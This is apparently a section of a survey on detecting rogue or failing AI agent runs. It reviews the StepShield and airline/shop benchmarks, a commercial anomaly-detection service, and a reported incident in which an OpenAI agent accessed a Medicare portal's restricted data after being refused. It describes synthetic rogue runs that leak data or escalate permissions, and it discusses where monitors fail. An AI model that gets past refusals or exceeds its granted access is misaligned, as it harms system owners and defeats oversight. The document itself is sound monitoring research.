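*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that write code, is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of policy anomalies. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote its pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair on the same task. In the clean run, the agent does the task faithfully. In the rogue run, it also does something unauthorised from a known step onwards, such as sending out confidential data or giving itself extra permissions. The rogue behaviour follows 127 patterns drawn from security databases, reports of AI incidents and the researchers' experience with deployed agents.

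The full dataset has 9,429 runs, but the main comparison uses 108 rogue and 108 clean runs based on patterns not used to develop the detectors. A rogue agent does legitimate work until its first unauthorised step, so any earlier alarm is false. Felicia and colleagues therefore measure the *early intervention rate*, which is the share of flagged rogue runs in which the detector's first alarm comes at the first unauthorised step or no more than three steps later. The detectors check each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm at the first unauthorised step could still prevent the damage.

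The table's last column is recall multiplied by the early intervention rate, which gives the share of all rogue runs that the detector flagged in time.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | Early intervention rate | Flagged in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 types of rule | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Text patterns, then a language model if uncertain | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |
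| GPT-4.1 mini at every step | 95% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |

The text patterns appear to catch most rogue runs, but they also match a lot of harmless code. Their first alarm came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Choosing a step at random would have given about the same early intervention rate. Most of their recall therefore comes from false alarms in runs that later happened to go wrong. Using the patterns as a first stage also made the combined detector much worse than the language model alone.

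In the larger test set, 8.1% of the runs are rogue. At this base rate, Felicia and colleagues calculate a precision of 60% for GPT-4.1 mini and 8.9% for the text patterns. The 60% is imprecise because it depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from only 108 clean runs, six of which were flagged. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 2.6% to 11.6%, which corresponds to a precision of 76% to 42%. The base rate also depends on how many normal runs the researchers chose to generate. If one run in 100 were rogue, GPT-4.1 mini's precision would be about 15%.

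The language model's early intervention rate was lowest for extra permissions, at 0.72, and leaked data, at 0.78. It was 1.00 for destructive actions and malicious software packages. Each category has only about 18 rogue runs, so the exact order is uncertain. A language model wrote these runs as examples of misbehaviour, so no agent chose to misbehave in them. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that the thoughts and tool outputs are cleaner than real logs, and real misconduct could be harder to recognise.

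### Behaviour or only length?

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares several detectors with baselines that use only the length of a run. The agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and the final state of the company's database determines whether a run succeeded. The main dataset has 596 failed and 64 successful runs by Llama 3.1 8B.

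| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Repeated steps | 0.67 |
| Step sequences that are rare in successful runs | 0.62 |
| Difference between the agent's text and its text in successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.43 |
| Activity inside the agent's own network | 0.79 |

Counting steps worked better than every other method except the last. The researchers wrote their own versions of the published methods for detecting repeated steps and rare sequences, and these may not match the originals exactly. Transcript length is also an unreliable sign of failure, because failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones (an AUROC of 0.74), but failed shop runs tended to be slightly shorter (0.46).

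The best detector measures how many standard deviations the activity in the agent's network just before each action lies from the average in successful runs. This is similar to a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. The most unusual step determines the score for the run. When Naagarajan and Streif statistically removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68, so length explains only part of the result. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its language model may not have.

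The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. When GPT-4o played the customer, the detector based on the agent's text had an AUROC of 0.81. This fell to 0.55 when a local open model played the customer and all other settings stayed the same. The detector based on internal activity scored 0.78 with GPT-4o and 0.81 with the local model. A tester who had used only GPT-4o would have concluded that the two detectors were about equally good.

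Tests of whether a detector can locate an error need a simple baseline too. In three of the datasets, always guessing the last step is right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these failures, no single step made success impossible, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. For failures where replaying the run confirms a decisive step, guessing the last step does little better than chance. On agent runs, none of the methods Naagarajan and Streif tried was reliably better than the best rule based on position alone.

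TrajBench may have a related problem, though not necessarily at the last step. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that models named the right step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it, so they also required a description of the error. In both TrajBench and Trajectory Guard, inserted steps make many anomalous runs longer than the normal runs they came from, so both need a baseline that only counts steps.

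### Why detectors miss omissions

Naagarajan and Streif call a failure an *omission* if the agent stops when it could still have completed the task. For example, the airline's agent might find the booking, explain the refund rules and transfer the customer to a member of staff without issuing the refund. Of the 596 failures, 530 were omissions. In the other 66 (11%), the agent made a change that made the task impossible to complete.

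In an omission, the agent leaves out a step, but every step it does take can be normal. It takes no forbidden action, the tools work, and no step needs to repeat, so a loop detector has little to find. The policy and transition terms can all be ordinary. A detector that adds up the surprise of individual steps may even give the run a low score because the run ended early.

The language model in the table, Mistral Small 24B, was little help in detecting the missing refund because it classified 99% of all runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to failure did no better, with an AUROC of 0.43. Naagarajan and Streif explain that a successful run can end with the same polite transfer as a run with an omission, and that the difference is in the database. The test used one model and one prompt, so a stronger model might do better. Giving the model the final database state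 and a list of the task's requirements would probably help more.

Even the detector based on internal activity has difficulty detecting failures that leave no visible trace. On a subset without tool errors, its AUROC was 0.62. On the main dataset, with a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

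### Testing on more than one benchmark

A detector should be tested on more than one benchmark, because each benchmark has its own clues. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven studies of detectors for agent runs, including TrajAD and Trajectory Guard. Six reported no test on a different benchmark, and the other five reported only a partial one, for example with the same agents and tools or without any normal runs. The paper is not presented as a systematic review, so it may have missed better-tested detectors.

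A benchmark can also become outdated, because new language models make different mistakes and may have been trained on the test tasks. *MAADBench* (2026) addresses this for teams of agents by generating new tasks and runs whenever the models change. The program that generates the runs also labels the anomalous steps, so new runs don't need to be labeled by hand. The first release has 5,200 runs by teams based on five language models.

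### A statistical check followed by a language model

Google has added a service called Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview, to its commercial platform for running agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then examines these sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. If necessary, the service also analyses individual tool calls and their inputs. This saves money because the expensive language model processes only a fraction of the traffic.

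The service covers both kinds of anomaly. Its rogue-agent category includes agents that abandon their assigned role or depart from their instructions. Another covers endless loops, repeated retries and errors that spread from one part of a system to another. The overview gives no accuracy figures for any of these anomalies.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example in which a user asks an agent for a shop's stock list, 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical check flags the number of calls and the repetition, and the language model then identifies systematic copying. The service reports a critical problem with 95% probability.

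In this example, the agent does what the user asks, so its policy hasn't changed, and any suspicious intention is the user's. An employee who needs the full list for an annual stock check could produce the same trajectory. A test of the service should therefore include legitimate requests like this as negative controls. We can't interpret the 95% probability without knowing how often findings with that probability are correct.

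As with two-stage robot monitors, the language model can't catch an anomaly that the statistical check misses. The check may be especially likely to miss omissions, since they can occur without an unusual number of calls. A tester should measure the statistical check separately and report results for each kind of anomaly.

The analysis runs alongside the agent without slowing it down, but an action can finish before an alarm arrives. Help Net Security reports that developers can use the findings to block later tool calls or stop the agent at a later turn. This may be enough to end a loop or stop the copying of a catalogue partway through, but it comes too late if the first unauthorised action does the damage. StepShield assumes that the detector checks each action before it runs, which isn't the case here, so its early intervention rates would be too optimistic for this kind of service.

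### An agent that tried another way after a refusal

A real anomaly can be hard to place in either category, as a recent incident shows. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending visited a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from certain information, which the agent then accessed without authorisation. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

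OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the breach until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will also examine why the government's own systems didn't detect it. The twelve weeks are not a detection delay in the technical sense, because they include any time OpenAI took to notify the government after discovering the breach.

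As far as the public accounts show, the agent's goal didn't change, since it was still looking for spending figures. The refusal was a normal response from the portal, so the environment wasn't faulty either. The anomaly was the method the agent used after the refusal. A detector that infers the agent's goal might miss this, because the unauthorised access served the assigned task. It would also need information about what the agent was allowed to do.

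Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a system should treat a refusal followed by a different attempt as a warning sign. This is a sensible feature for a detector because it depends on the order of events, which a count of tool calls does not capture. On its own, it would probably raise many false alarms. Agents often try another source when a website is down or a search returns nothing, and an agent refused a restricted file may properly use a published summary instead.

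A test for this kind of anomaly could compare three versions of the same run. In the first, a website fails for technical reasons and the agent uses another public source. In the second, the website refuses access and the agent again uses another public source. In the third, the website refuses access and the agent obtains the restricted information without permission. Only the third should raise an alarm. A detector that flags all three is responding to the change of approach, and one that flags only the last two is responding to the refusal.

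The Australian case also provided natural negative controls. The government initially thought that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with three other public websites, including the national health statistics agency's. Marles later said that these interactions appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. A detector that flagged every visit to a government statistics site would have caught the Medicare breach, but would also have flagged these harmless visits.

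Arora adds that a monitor depends on the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations deploy agents without specifying what they may do. A test also depends on a specified boundary. If the tester has not written down the agent's permissions before the run, whether a new route is labelled resourceful or unauthorised may depend on who labels it.
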